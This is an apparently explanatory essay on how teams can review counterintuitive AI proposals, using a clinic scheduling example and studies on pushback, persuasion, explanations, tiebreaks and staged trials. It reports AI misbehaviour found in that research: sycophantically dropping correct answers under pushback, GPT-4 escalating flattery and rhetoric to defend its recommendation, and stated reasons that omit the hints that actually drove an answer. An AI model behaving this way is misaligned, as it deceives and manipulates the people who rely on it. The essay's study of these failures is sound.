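In one task, six of the models had to follow a small program for a number of rounds and say whether its result was above or below a threshold. Two Anthropic models responded very differently to pushback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback, but in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. At least 84% of the replies with working ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user stated a fairly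 confident contrary opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. In one conversation, it had worked through 54 rounds and reached the correct side, but after the pushback it said it was recalculating, showed no working and gave a new, wrong value.

The wording of the pushback also matters. On a set of moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. A team that has seen an AI keep its answer under one kind of challenge therefore can't assume it will do so under another. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they might do better with it on.

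A plausible argument can have the same effect as social pressure. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran et al., 2026) showed models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, without suggesting that anyone disagreed. Seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23%, and 30% when told it had written the argument itself. These models also ran without reasoning.

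*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that a user who doubts a correct answer is the person least able to notice that the AI is wrong to retract it. Counterintuitive recommendations attract the most doubt, so a sycophantic AI will tend to withdraw the proposals that the team could not have produced on its own.

Objections that a model withholds are harder to count than those it retracts, because there is no retraction to see. Some published scores also measure something other than whether a model stands by its objections. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 and Opus 5 an average of 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. That audit looks for excessive praise, agreement or apology that nobody asked for, so a model could score well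 on it and still politely abandon a correct answer.

### Answering doubt with rhetoric

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues observed the opposite failure at Boston Consulting Group. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes their study, in which 72 consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when consultants tried to check the model's answers.

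When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics and other supporting information. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them it was making an effort, but kept the same conclusion. If they still objected, it used more kinds of appeal together, including claims about its own credibility. In one reply, it apologised for "the confusion" but blamed the consultant, suggesting that they had supplied no financial data.

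GPT-4 sounded sycophantic in these conversations but kept the same conclusion when challenged, so an apology doesn't show that the model has reconsidered. A team should ignore the tone and compare the recommendation before and after the challenge.

The study has limits as evidence about current systems. Downes objects that the researchers tested the GPT-4 of 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If several brands were reasonable investments, the model was not necessarily wrong to defend its choice. The published summaries also leave the study's size unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, and the 72 may be the ones who tried to validate the output.

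### Why holding firm and backing down prove little

Suppose a team thinks an AI's recommendation is 50% likely to be right and asks, "Are you sure?" By Bayes' rule, the reply is evidence only if the AI tends to reply differently when it is right than when it is wrong. The table shows four hypothetical systems.

| How the system responds to doubt | Holds firm when right | Holds firm when wrong | Chance it was right if it holds firm | Chance it was right if it backs down |
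|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends everything | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives way to everyone | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Rechecks its work | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| Drops correct answers more readily | 20% | 35% | 36% | 55% |

With the last system, the team should become slightly more confident in a recommendation after the AI withdraws it. Haiku 4.5 behaved somewhat like that system on the program task, while Sonnet 4.6 was more like the system that rechecks its work. But a team seldom knows which kind it has, and the same model can respond differently to different wording.

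A model can also hold firm because of bad reasons, so including reasons in the conversation doesn't solve the problem. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a worked calculation as its earlier answer. When they planted a mistake in the calculation, the model was less likely to abandon the wrong answer under a plain challenge than when its earlier answer stated only the wrong value.

A team that questions an AI's proposal learns more from what the AI adds than from whether it stands by its conclusion. If the AI corrects an arithmetic error or produces a document it had not used before, the team can check the new sum or read the document. If the AI only repeats or withdraws its conclusion, the team should return to the evidence it had before asking.

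### When the AI argues better than anyone in the room

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to settle the disagreement through a debate between the AI and the team's most sceptical member. The preprint, first released in June 2026, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

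The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its lead was still about 4 points after they had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place. Among people who opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

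The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell which partners were making things up.

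These were conversations between strangers about political opinions, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. A team that knows its subject may be harder to persuade. But if its members judge a proposal only by which side argues better, they will tend to choose the AI's side whether or not it is right. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 for the restricted one. At five minutes a claim, checking them all would take about three hours instead of one. A team should therefore ask for the few claims the proposal depends on.

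Most of the effect also wore off. Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, 1.9 points remained of the AI's original 12.9-point gain. A company that signs a five-year lease right after such a conversation will be bound by the lease long after most of the persuasion has faded.

Arguments tailored to the listener raise a similar problem. In the stock-ranking experiment described earlier, Rahman and colleagues had the AI adjust its arguments to some participants' values and circumstances but keep the recommendation and evidence the same. Tailoring raised the share who changed their ranking from 35% to 59%, but participants did not rate the advice as more correct or the AI as more trustworthy. In a team, an engineer and an accountant could each accept a proposal for reasons the other never hears. If the AI gives everyone the same case, they can examine it together.

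### What a useful challenge contains

Suppose a clinic has too many missed appointments, and its managers plan to buy a better reminder system. Their AI teammate writes, "Cancel the reminder system and replace the 2-to-4 p.m. appointments with evening ones." The managers can obey or refuse, but they have nothing to check. The same proposal is much more useful in this form:

| Part | What the AI writes |
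|---|---|
| Assumption it denies | Patients miss appointments mainly because they forget. |
| Evidence | In last year's booking records, three-quarters of the patients who missed an appointment had confirmed a reminder the day before. Patients missed 18% of appointments between 2 and 4 p.m. and 6% at other times. Evening appointments ranked first among eight options compared. |
| Confidence | 65% that patients would miss fewer than 10% of the evening appointments in the first three months. |
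| What would show it wrong | Phone 30 patients who missed an afternoon appointment. If most say they forgot, the proposal is probably wrong. |
| What the AI may not know | Whether staff can work evenings, and whether the clinic gives afternoon appointments to a particular kind of patient. |
| Nearest conventional alternative | Keep the present hours and send a second reminder two hours before each afternoon appointment. |

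Stating the assumption gives the managers one belief to examine. They may have taken forgetfulness for granted because every reminder company mentions it. They can open the records the evidence comes from, and knowing how many options were compared helps them see that the winner's estimate is probably too high.

The confidence figure refers to an event that will or won't happen by a certain date, so the clinic can later compare it with the result. The clinic couldn't score "65% confident in this plan" because it doesn't specify an event or a date. The managers should trust the figure only if the AI's past forecasts were well calibrated.

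The telephone calls are a cheap way for the managers to find out that the AI is wrong before they change anyone's hours. (Whether its stated reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

The AI's list of what it may not know shows people where to look for private information. The receptionist might point out that the clinic gives most afternoon appointments to new patients, who miss more appointments at any hour. In that case, the 18% figure is confounded and evening appointments may not help. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's experiments, described earlier, support this part of the form.

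Finally, the conventional alternative shows the managers what they would give up by accepting or refusing. A second reminder takes little effort, so the evening plan has to be better than a second reminder, not just better than doing nothing. The managers might also combine the two.

The challenge takes about a minute and a half to read. The form combines findings from different studies, but none of the experiments described so far tested the form itself, so a team should adapt it to its own work.

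If a manager replies only that the plan sounds wrong, the AI should recheck its figures, show the check and keep its confidence at 65% if nothing has changed. If the receptionist tells it about the new patients, it should lower its confidence and explain why. After that, it should say no more unless someone asks a question or supplies another fact, because more arguments for the same conclusion would repeat what GPT-4 did to the consultants.

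### When to speak

Even a well-written objection takes time to consider. Suppose a meeting costs $300 an hour in salaries, so discussing an objection for ten minutes costs $50. If the objection has a 5% chance of being right and would save $600 if it is, it is worth $30 on average and the AI should leave it out. If it would save $20,000, it is worth $1,000 on average and the AI should raise it, even though it is very likely to be wrong.

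Minor objections have a second drawback, because people stop reading messages from a system that constantly interrupts them. Suppose an AI could raise 40 sound objections in a month, two worth $10,000 each and 38 worth $100 each. If it raises only the two large ones, the team acts on 90% of them and gains $18,000 on average. If it raises all 40, the team gets tired of them and acts on 30%, which gains about $7,100, less than half as much, even though the extra objections were all correct.

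The AI will sometimes misjudge which objections are important, so it shouldn't discard the ones it considers minor. It can put them in a list that people open when they have time, much as AI Consult separated its yellow advice from its red alerts. A team that usually hears objections may also take silence as approval, and the list helps prevent that.

The best time for an AI to make an unwelcome proposal is usually after people have written down what they think and before they commit to anything. If they hear it before forming an initial judgment, they have nothing of their own to compare it with. Once they have announced the plan to customers, changing course is expensive and embarrassing. A danger that needs immediate action is an exception, and the AI should then start with the action and leave the full explanation until afterwards.

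### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish documents on how their models should handle disagreement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI's summary of an earlier version says models should help users "make their own best decisions", which includes not steering them with an agenda.

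OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* list two changes that matter for unwelcome proposals: clearer guidance on "false or unsupported premises" and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first concerns the assumption the AI is challenging. An assistant that points out a false premise is acting more like a teammate than a tool, even if its developer calls it something else. The second concerns what the AI may not know.

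The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 treats honesty as close to an absolute rule. Anthropic asks Claude to give its real assessment even when that is unwelcome, to point out a course of action that seems mistaken while respecting the person's decision, and not to influence people by means that bypass their reasoning. The two companies therefore largely agree that a model should disagree openly, avoid manipulation and leave the choice to the user, and both approaches would rule out what GPT-4 did with the consultants.

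These documents describe what the companies intend, and their models don't always comply. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o followed the *Model Spec* 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those scores cover the whole document, so they don't show how often either model handles disagreement properly. The contrast between Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 is also a reason to test the particular model a team will use rather than rely on its developer's reputation.

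### Provocation and restraint

Some evidence favours an AI that provokes people, because individuals and groups tend to keep their existing views. In the pilot-selection experiment, the well-informed chatbot openly recommended the best candidate. A gentler system that mentioned this candidate last, as one possibility among several, might have had no effect.

There are also strong arguments for restraint. The AI may be wrong, and a contrarian AI can make people less willing to speak. Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest that an AI that sets out to win an argument may succeed even when its claims are false. The AI would then in effect have made the decision, even if people nominally had the final say.

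The arguments for provocation are mostly about what the AI proposes, while those for restraint are mostly about how hard and how often it pushes. An AI teammate can therefore deny a cherished assumption in its first sentence and still be brief, give people a way to prove it wrong and accept their decision. How provocative it should be also depends on how easily people can check what it says. When the clinic's managers plan next year's timetable, they have weeks to check by telephoning patients, so the AI should question whether forgetfulness is the problem. The receptionist can't use that objection while the waiting room is full, so the AI should save it for the planning meeting.

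## Reviewing the proposal: independent judgments, explanations and second opinions

The clinic's managers now have a written proposal to review. Researchers have tested ways to keep at least one judgment free of the AI's influence, and ways to make people examine its advice more carefully.

### A tiebreaker who has not seen the AI's answer

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared two procedures for yes-or-no questions. Under the usual one, a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. The alternative, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, works like this:

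1. A person and the AI answer separately, and neither has the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing what the AI recommended, and that settles it.

The researchers simulated the tiebreaks using the ten sets of judgments described earlier. They paired people who had judged the same case without an AI and counted how often each pair and the AI would have reached the right answer. The tiebreak procedure was more accurate than advice in every set, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

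The procedures can give different results only when the first person and the AI disagree.

| Who was right | Final answer correct when the person sees the AI's advice | Final answer correct when a second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 34% | 71% |
| The person | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer. This protected them when the AI was wrong but cost them a lot when it was right. A tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend. (In four of the ten sets, different people worked with and without the AI, so the researchers had to estimate how often advice changed someone's mind.)

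The paper has a formula for each procedure. Let *h* be people's accuracy and *a* the AI's, as before. Let *c* be the share of correct AI answers that a person adopts when they contradict her own, and *w* the share of wrong ones. If errors are independent,

accuracy with advice = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)*ac*

accuracy with a tiebreak = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

Advice works only if people can tell good advice from bad, which means a high *c* and a low *w*, whereas a tiebreak only requires them to be good at the task, because the second person just answers the question. With *h* = 0.70, *a* = 0.77 and the observed rates *c* = 0.34 and *w* = 0.20, the formulas give these results.

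| | With advice | With a tiebreak |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Only the person right, and her answer wins | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| Only the AI right, and its answer wins | 7.9% | 16.2% |
| Total | about 75% | about 81% |

The formula predicts a gain of nearly 7 points, well above the 4.45 the researchers measured. It assumes that tiebreakers are right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is right, but they did much worse when the AI was wrong, because people and AI share some of their errors.

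The observed rates give a more realistic estimate. Only the AI was right in 21% of cases, only the person in 13%, and both in 56%. A tiebreak would therefore be right in 56 + (0.71 × 21) + (0.47 × 13), or about 77% of cases, compared with about 73.5% for advice. This 3.5-point gap doesn't match the measured gain exactly because the rates are rounded averages over ten very different tasks.

The AI alone was also right 77% of the time, so a team would have done about as well on average by accepting every AI answer. With the tiebreak, though, at least one person has always reached the final answer unaided.

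That guarantee is a problem for a counterintuitive recommendation. If 95% of a team's members would reject a proposal on first sight, the tiebreaker will almost certainly reject it too, for the same reason. Nearly all professional players would have rejected Move 37 if asked to break a tie over it. The procedure works better when competent people disagree. When everyone shares the assumption that the AI contradicts, it is more useful to ask a second person a narrower question. The clinic's managers could ask a colleague who hasn't heard the proposal to look through the booking records and say why patients miss appointments.

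A tiebreak also takes time. The AI and the first person disagreed in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and in about a third on average. In 100 cases, a team would therefore need about 33 extra judgments to get four or five more right answers, or roughly seven judgments for each. That may be worth the time for a suspected cancer but not for a hotel review.

The choice of tiebreaker also matters. When one of the weaker performers answered first, a strong tiebreaker made the procedure 17 points more accurate than giving that person AI advice, while a weak one made it about a point less accurate. An organisation with few experts can therefore have them review only the disputed cases, as tiebreakers.

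### When a written reason helps

When a team asks an AI to explain itself to check whether it is right, the kind of explanation may affect how often the team overrules it. At Tapestry, employees who could see how a simple formula worked overruled it more often. A fluent written rationale seems to make people overrule a recommendation less often.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 entries to a competition for social-impact projects. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of them were experts and 156 were community screeners. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

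The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, especially when it advised rejection, but led to no better decisions than the recommendation alone. Evaluators were more likely to follow a rationale if it was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), found that rationales raised compliance by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria and made no difference on objective ones. Evaluators can check whether an entry meets an objective criterion, so a well-written paragraph is less likely to sway them.

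The 2025 abstract reports that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the researchers as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. According to the article, evaluators who read rationales wrongly rejected more entries because they stopped overriding the AI's mistaken rejections.

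"Wrongly" here means that an independent panel of experts would have let the entry through, though such a panel can also misjudge an unusual idea. The result is still relevant to counterintuitive proposals. Lane and colleagues warn that rationales may lead people to reject promising unconventional entries. In this setting the AI's rationales often favored the safe choice, so people who saw promise in an unusual idea needed to resist them.

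Other experiments have had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that narrative explanations, however persuasive, raised reliance somewhat but barely changed accuracy compared with the AI's predictions alone. In 2021, researchers from the University of Washington and Microsoft found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. DHInsights (2026) describes a study of skin-lesion diagnosis by family doctors and laypeople in which explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

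Berger and colleagues examined 16 versions of AI advice with explanations and found no consistent sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The tiebreak did better than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons and about equally well in two. It did worse in the other three, all of which involved the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were hardly better than a coin flip and made poor tiebreakers.

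Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's 2023 paper *In Search of Verifiability* proposes a reason for such results. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For example, if an AI only names the correct exit of a maze, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, but if it also draws its route, she can follow the line. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes in 2023 and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking easy.

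This fits the screening experiment. Nobody can verify in a few minutes that a young project will succeed, so a rationale for rejecting it can persuade but gives the evaluator little to check. By the same argument, "three-quarters of the patients who missed an appointment had confirmed a reminder" is useful to the clinic's managers because they can check it by counting entries in the booking records, which they can't do for a claim such as "modern patients value flexibility".

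An explanation can also show people how to use their private information. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes an experiment about a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the applicant's employment. Suppose a loan officer knows that the applicant spent the gap finishing a degree. She can't tell from the label alone whether to adjust it, but she can if the AI names the gap as its reason. The researchers found that people undervalue explanations because they don't foresee this use.

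In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that systems should stop recommending one option and defending it. Under his "evaluative AI", people name the options they are considering and the system gives the evidence for and against each, so people have to weigh the evidence instead of accepting or refusing a recommendation. However, a team with a blind spot may never name the option it needs. The AI teammate should therefore be able to add an option, and should give the evidence for and against that one too. For the clinic, this would mean arguments for and against both evening appointments and the reminder system.

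### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. On new questions, the models leaned towards A even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When the models had evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Developers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may do better, but a team can't tell from the text of an explanation whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

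How much this matters depends on why the team wants the reasons. To judge a single objection, such as the earlier one that a lease forbids selling food, the team can read the lease and ignore how the AI reached its conclusion.

That doesn't help when the team wants to know whether to trust the AI on the next case. Doctors caught the false asthma rule in the pneumonia project because they could read it. A language model asked to justify a low risk score for a patient with asthma might have cited the patient's age and clear X-ray. The doctors would have confirmed both facts and missed the error.

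A team can test a reason the AI gives by changing the data behind it. If the AI recommends evening appointments because patients confirmed their reminders, the managers can give it the same records without the confirmations and ask again in a new conversation. If it still recommends evening appointments with the same confidence, the confirmations probably did not matter much. Repeating each version a few times makes the comparison more reliable, since a language model's answer can vary between runs. The test takes minutes, but it works only for reasons that the team can remove from the data.

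### Making people think before they agree

Some designs try to make people think harder about the AI's advice, whatever explanation comes with it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Depending on the version, people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to see it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

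Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation has a drawback that an experiment can miss if it measures only over-reliance. Berger and colleagues found that people tend to keep their own answers even when the AI is right. Once people have written down an initial judgment, they may start defending it. A team can reduce this problem by letting someone who didn't write the judgment settle the disagreement.

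*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. In the trial, 70 US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with the help of a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using conventional resources and then consulted the AI. In both groups, the system produced a table that compared the doctor's diagnoses with its own and listed evidence for and against each, much as Miller proposes.

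| | AI first (27 doctors) | AI second (43 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Score before seeing the AI | – | 75% |
| Final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Cases in which the AI's list included all three of the doctor's first diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

The overall difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, nor was the difference in time. On the decisions that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better, a significant difference. In the group that saw it second, consulting the AI raised the score on those decisions in 52 cases, left it unchanged in 83 and lowered it in 12.

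These results seem to contradict the advice to decide first, but the AI's high accuracy in this trial weakens that conclusion. The AI alone averaged 87%, higher than either group, so anything that made doctors defer to it would tend to raise their scores. Reading a less reliable AI's answer first could lower their scores, as it did for the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions about mammograms.

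The last row of the table shows the other feature. When the AI went second, it had the doctor's answers, and it repeated all three of her diagnoses in almost half of the sampled cases, even though it had been told to analyze the case independently. The figures come from only 58 cases that the researchers examined afterwards, but the difference is very large. So the doctors who decided first got a second opinion that leaned towards their own. A doctor who has overlooked a rare disease needs the AI to mention it, and the AI is less likely to do so if she has just given it three common diagnoses.

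The trial therefore never tested a workflow in which the team and the AI both judge independently. A team can easily arrange this by giving the AI the facts of the case without the team's opinion, and having members write down their own judgments before they see the AI's. If the AI needs to comment on the team's plan, it can do so afterwards.

Some of the trial's gain from 75% to 82% may have come from looking at each case twice, because the same doctors answered before and after consulting the AI. Everett and colleagues also describe their results as hypotheses for further study, because the doctors worked from written cases and didn't treat real patients.

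### Warning people about doubtful advice

Another approach is to keep the order the same and tell people which recommendations to distrust. After the first trial in Pakistan showed that planted errors misled trained doctors, Qazi and colleagues ran a second one with 72 doctors and posted the results in June 2026. The doctors could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each of six written cases, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors were also given the model's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a green, yellow or red light.

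The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. Doctors with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small. Doctors also received both aids together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the coloured lights from the effect of the reminder that the model makes mistakes.

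A language model may also catch planted errors more easily than its own. The trial's registered design lists GPT-5.1, the model behind the advice, as one of the three raters. GPT-5.1 had not made the planted errors, so it had a fair chance of spotting them. When it makes a mistake of its own because it has learned something false, it may well rate that mistake highly.

For a counterintuitive recommendation, the opposite mistake is just as likely. Raters that have learned conventional medicine may give a red light to sound advice because it is unconventional. The 7.6 points is an average over good and bad advice, so it doesn't show how often the warnings turned doctors away from a correct diagnosis. Before using such lights, a team should count how many of its past surprising recommendations would have received a red light, and how many of those were right.

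### Second opinions from other AIs

The coloured lights were in effect second opinions from other AIs, which are cheap and take seconds. But agreement between AIs adds little evidence if they make the same mistakes, and language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Models often learn from much of the same text, so they can all pick up a misconception that is common in it.

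A simple calculation shows what shared errors do to a second opinion. Suppose a second AI merely repeats the first one's answer in a share *s* of cases, and otherwise judges independently with accuracy *b*. On a yes-or-no question, its agreement multiplies the odds that the recommendation is right by

[*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*] / [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)],

while its disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *b*)/*b*, whatever *s* is. The table assumes that the team gives the recommendation a 50% chance before it asks the second AI, and that *b* is 80%.

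| Share of cases in which the second AI only repeats the first | Chance the recommendation is right if they agree | Chance it is right if they disagree | How often they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Half | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Four-fifths | 53% | 20% | 10% |

As the models become more alike, their agreement loses almost all its value as evidence, but a disagreement is as informative as before. A second AI is therefore more useful for flagging a possible mistake than for confirming a recommendation. Real models don't divide cases so neatly into ones they copy and ones they judge, and they may share more errors on strange questions than on ordinary ones. But if a second AI hasn't disagreed with the first in a month of use, the team should not count its approval as evidence.

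The second AI also has to work without seeing the first one's answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports that a message from another model can turn a language model's correct answer into a wrong one. On the larger of the study's question sets, neither labelling the message as unverified tool output nor removing its source made a detectable difference, and an explicit instruction to put the evidence first did not help. Pasting one AI's proposal into another and asking whether it looks right is therefore a poor way to get a second opinion. It is better to give the second AI the original records and the question.

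Sometimes the models disagree because the question has no settled answer. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study in which researchers put four difficult questions about hospital care to six language models, five times each. The models' recommendations differed significantly. A doctor who asked only one model would have seen a single confident answer and might not have learned that the decision was close.

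More opinions do not always help the person reading them. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment with 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. They then read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers in turn, and answered again.

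Each adviser was a small decision tree, a program that reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about the case, rather than a separate language model. GPT-4o put the tree's reasons into words. The researchers chose trees that were each right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases, so no adviser was better than another. If such advisers erred independently, a majority of three would be right about 78% of the time and a majority of five about 84%. But all the trees had learned from the same 500 records, so many of their errors would have overlapped.

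People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but having five did not improve accuracy further. When nearly all the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to go along with the rest, while wide disagreement left people confused and less able to judge whom to follow. In a further test with three advisers, making the advisers' manner more human made them seem more useful on some tasks but did not make people conform more on average.

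Three AIs therefore seem a sensible number to consult, as long as someone reads the dissenting opinion instead of just counting votes. A majority vote among AIs has the same weakness as a human tiebreak, because it discards any proposal that only one of them makes. Suppose two models advise the clinic to buy the reminder system and a third recommends evening appointments. If only the third considered the time of each missed appointment, the managers should look at those times before they follow the majority.

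## Testing a proposal and adopting it in stages

After all this review, the clinic's managers may still disagree about evening appointments, with no new arguments to offer. One is sure that patients simply forget, and another finds the AI's case convincing. They could open the clinic two evenings a week and count who turns up. If the sceptic expects patients to miss 18% of the evening appointments and the supporter expects 7%, the count will probably show whose estimate is closer, regardless of who is more senior or argues better. They can run this test without first understanding why the proposal might work, just as Shields and colleagues measured the yield from their program's unusual ligand without ever explaining why it worked.

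The managers should write down their predictions before the trial starts. If they both expect about 10%, the trial won't settle their argument, and they need to find something on which their predictions differ.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the managers think the evening plan has a 32% chance of being right. In thousands of dollars, it gains the clinic 100 if it is right and loses 50 if it is wrong. On average, adopting it at once is worth

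0.32 × 100 − 0.68 × 50 = −2.

Keeping the present hours is worth 0, so without a test they should refuse. (The threshold for acting is 33% here, so they only just fall short.) Now suppose that a test costing 5 would show conclusively whether the plan works. They would adopt the plan only if it passed, so they would never suffer the loss:

0.32 × 100 − 5 = 27.

The plan they were about to reject is now worth 27, although nobody is more confident in it. At this cost, a conclusive test is worth running whenever the plan has a 5% to 90% chance of being right. A proposal that nearly everyone expects to fail can therefore be worth testing if the possible gain is large enough.

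Most real tests are slower or less reliable than this one.

| What the managers do | Average result |
|---|---|
| Reject the plan without a test | 0 |
| Adopt it at once | −2 |
| Run a conclusive test | 27 |
| Run a conclusive test that takes three of the ten months in which the gain would arrive | 17.4 |
| Run a test that passes 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones | 13.8 |
| Run a test that passes 60% of good plans and 50% of bad ones | −2.8 |

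The delay reduces the expected gain by 9.6 because the clinic misses three months of a gain it has a 32% chance of getting. With the better of the two imperfect tests, a pass raises the plan's chance of being right to 65%, well above the threshold for adopting it. With the worse one, a pass raises it only to 36%, which is barely enough to justify adopting the plan and too little to make the test worthwhile.

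Irreversible harm changes the result most. If being wrong would cost 2,000 and nobody could undo the damage, the threshold rises to 95%. A pass on the 80/20 test would not meet it, so the managers should not pay for the test. The test would be worth its price only if it passed no more than about 1.5% of bad plans. The test could also cause the harm itself. A 2% chance of that costs 40 on average, which is more than the 32 that knowing for certain about the plan could be worth.

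### Stages of adoption

A team can start with the tests that risk least and go on only if the proposal passes.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checking against past cases | Whether the proposal fails on cases with known results | What would have happened to those cases under different treatment |
| Running alongside the current process, with nobody acting on the output | Whether the AI's predictions hold under present conditions, and how often it disagrees with staff | What happens when people act on it |
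| Small, reversible trial | The effects of acting, and practical problems | Rare harms, slow effects and problems of scale |
| Wider use with limits | Less common harms and problems of scale | What would happen outside the limits |
| Continued monitoring | Whether results get worse as conditions change | How well the old method would do now, unless some cases still use it |

Testing a proposal on past cases is better for exposing a bad proposal than for confirming a good one. The pneumonia model would have passed this stage despite its false asthma rule. The clinic's records could mislead the managers in the same way if staff offered most afternoon appointments to new patients.

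In the second stage, the clinic could keep its usual hours while the AI predicts each morning which patients will miss their appointments. The managers lose very little if the predictions are poor, but even good predictions would leave them unsure whether the same patients would come at seven in the evening.

In the trial, the clinic could offer evening appointments to a random half of the patients who would otherwise get afternoon appointments. Random selection spreads new patients roughly evenly between the two groups, which deals with the receptionist's objection. The managers should decide beforehand how long the trial will last, what counts as success and what would make them stop early. For example, they might call the trial a success if patients miss fewer than 10% of evening appointments over three months, and stop early if the clinic twice has to open without a nurse.

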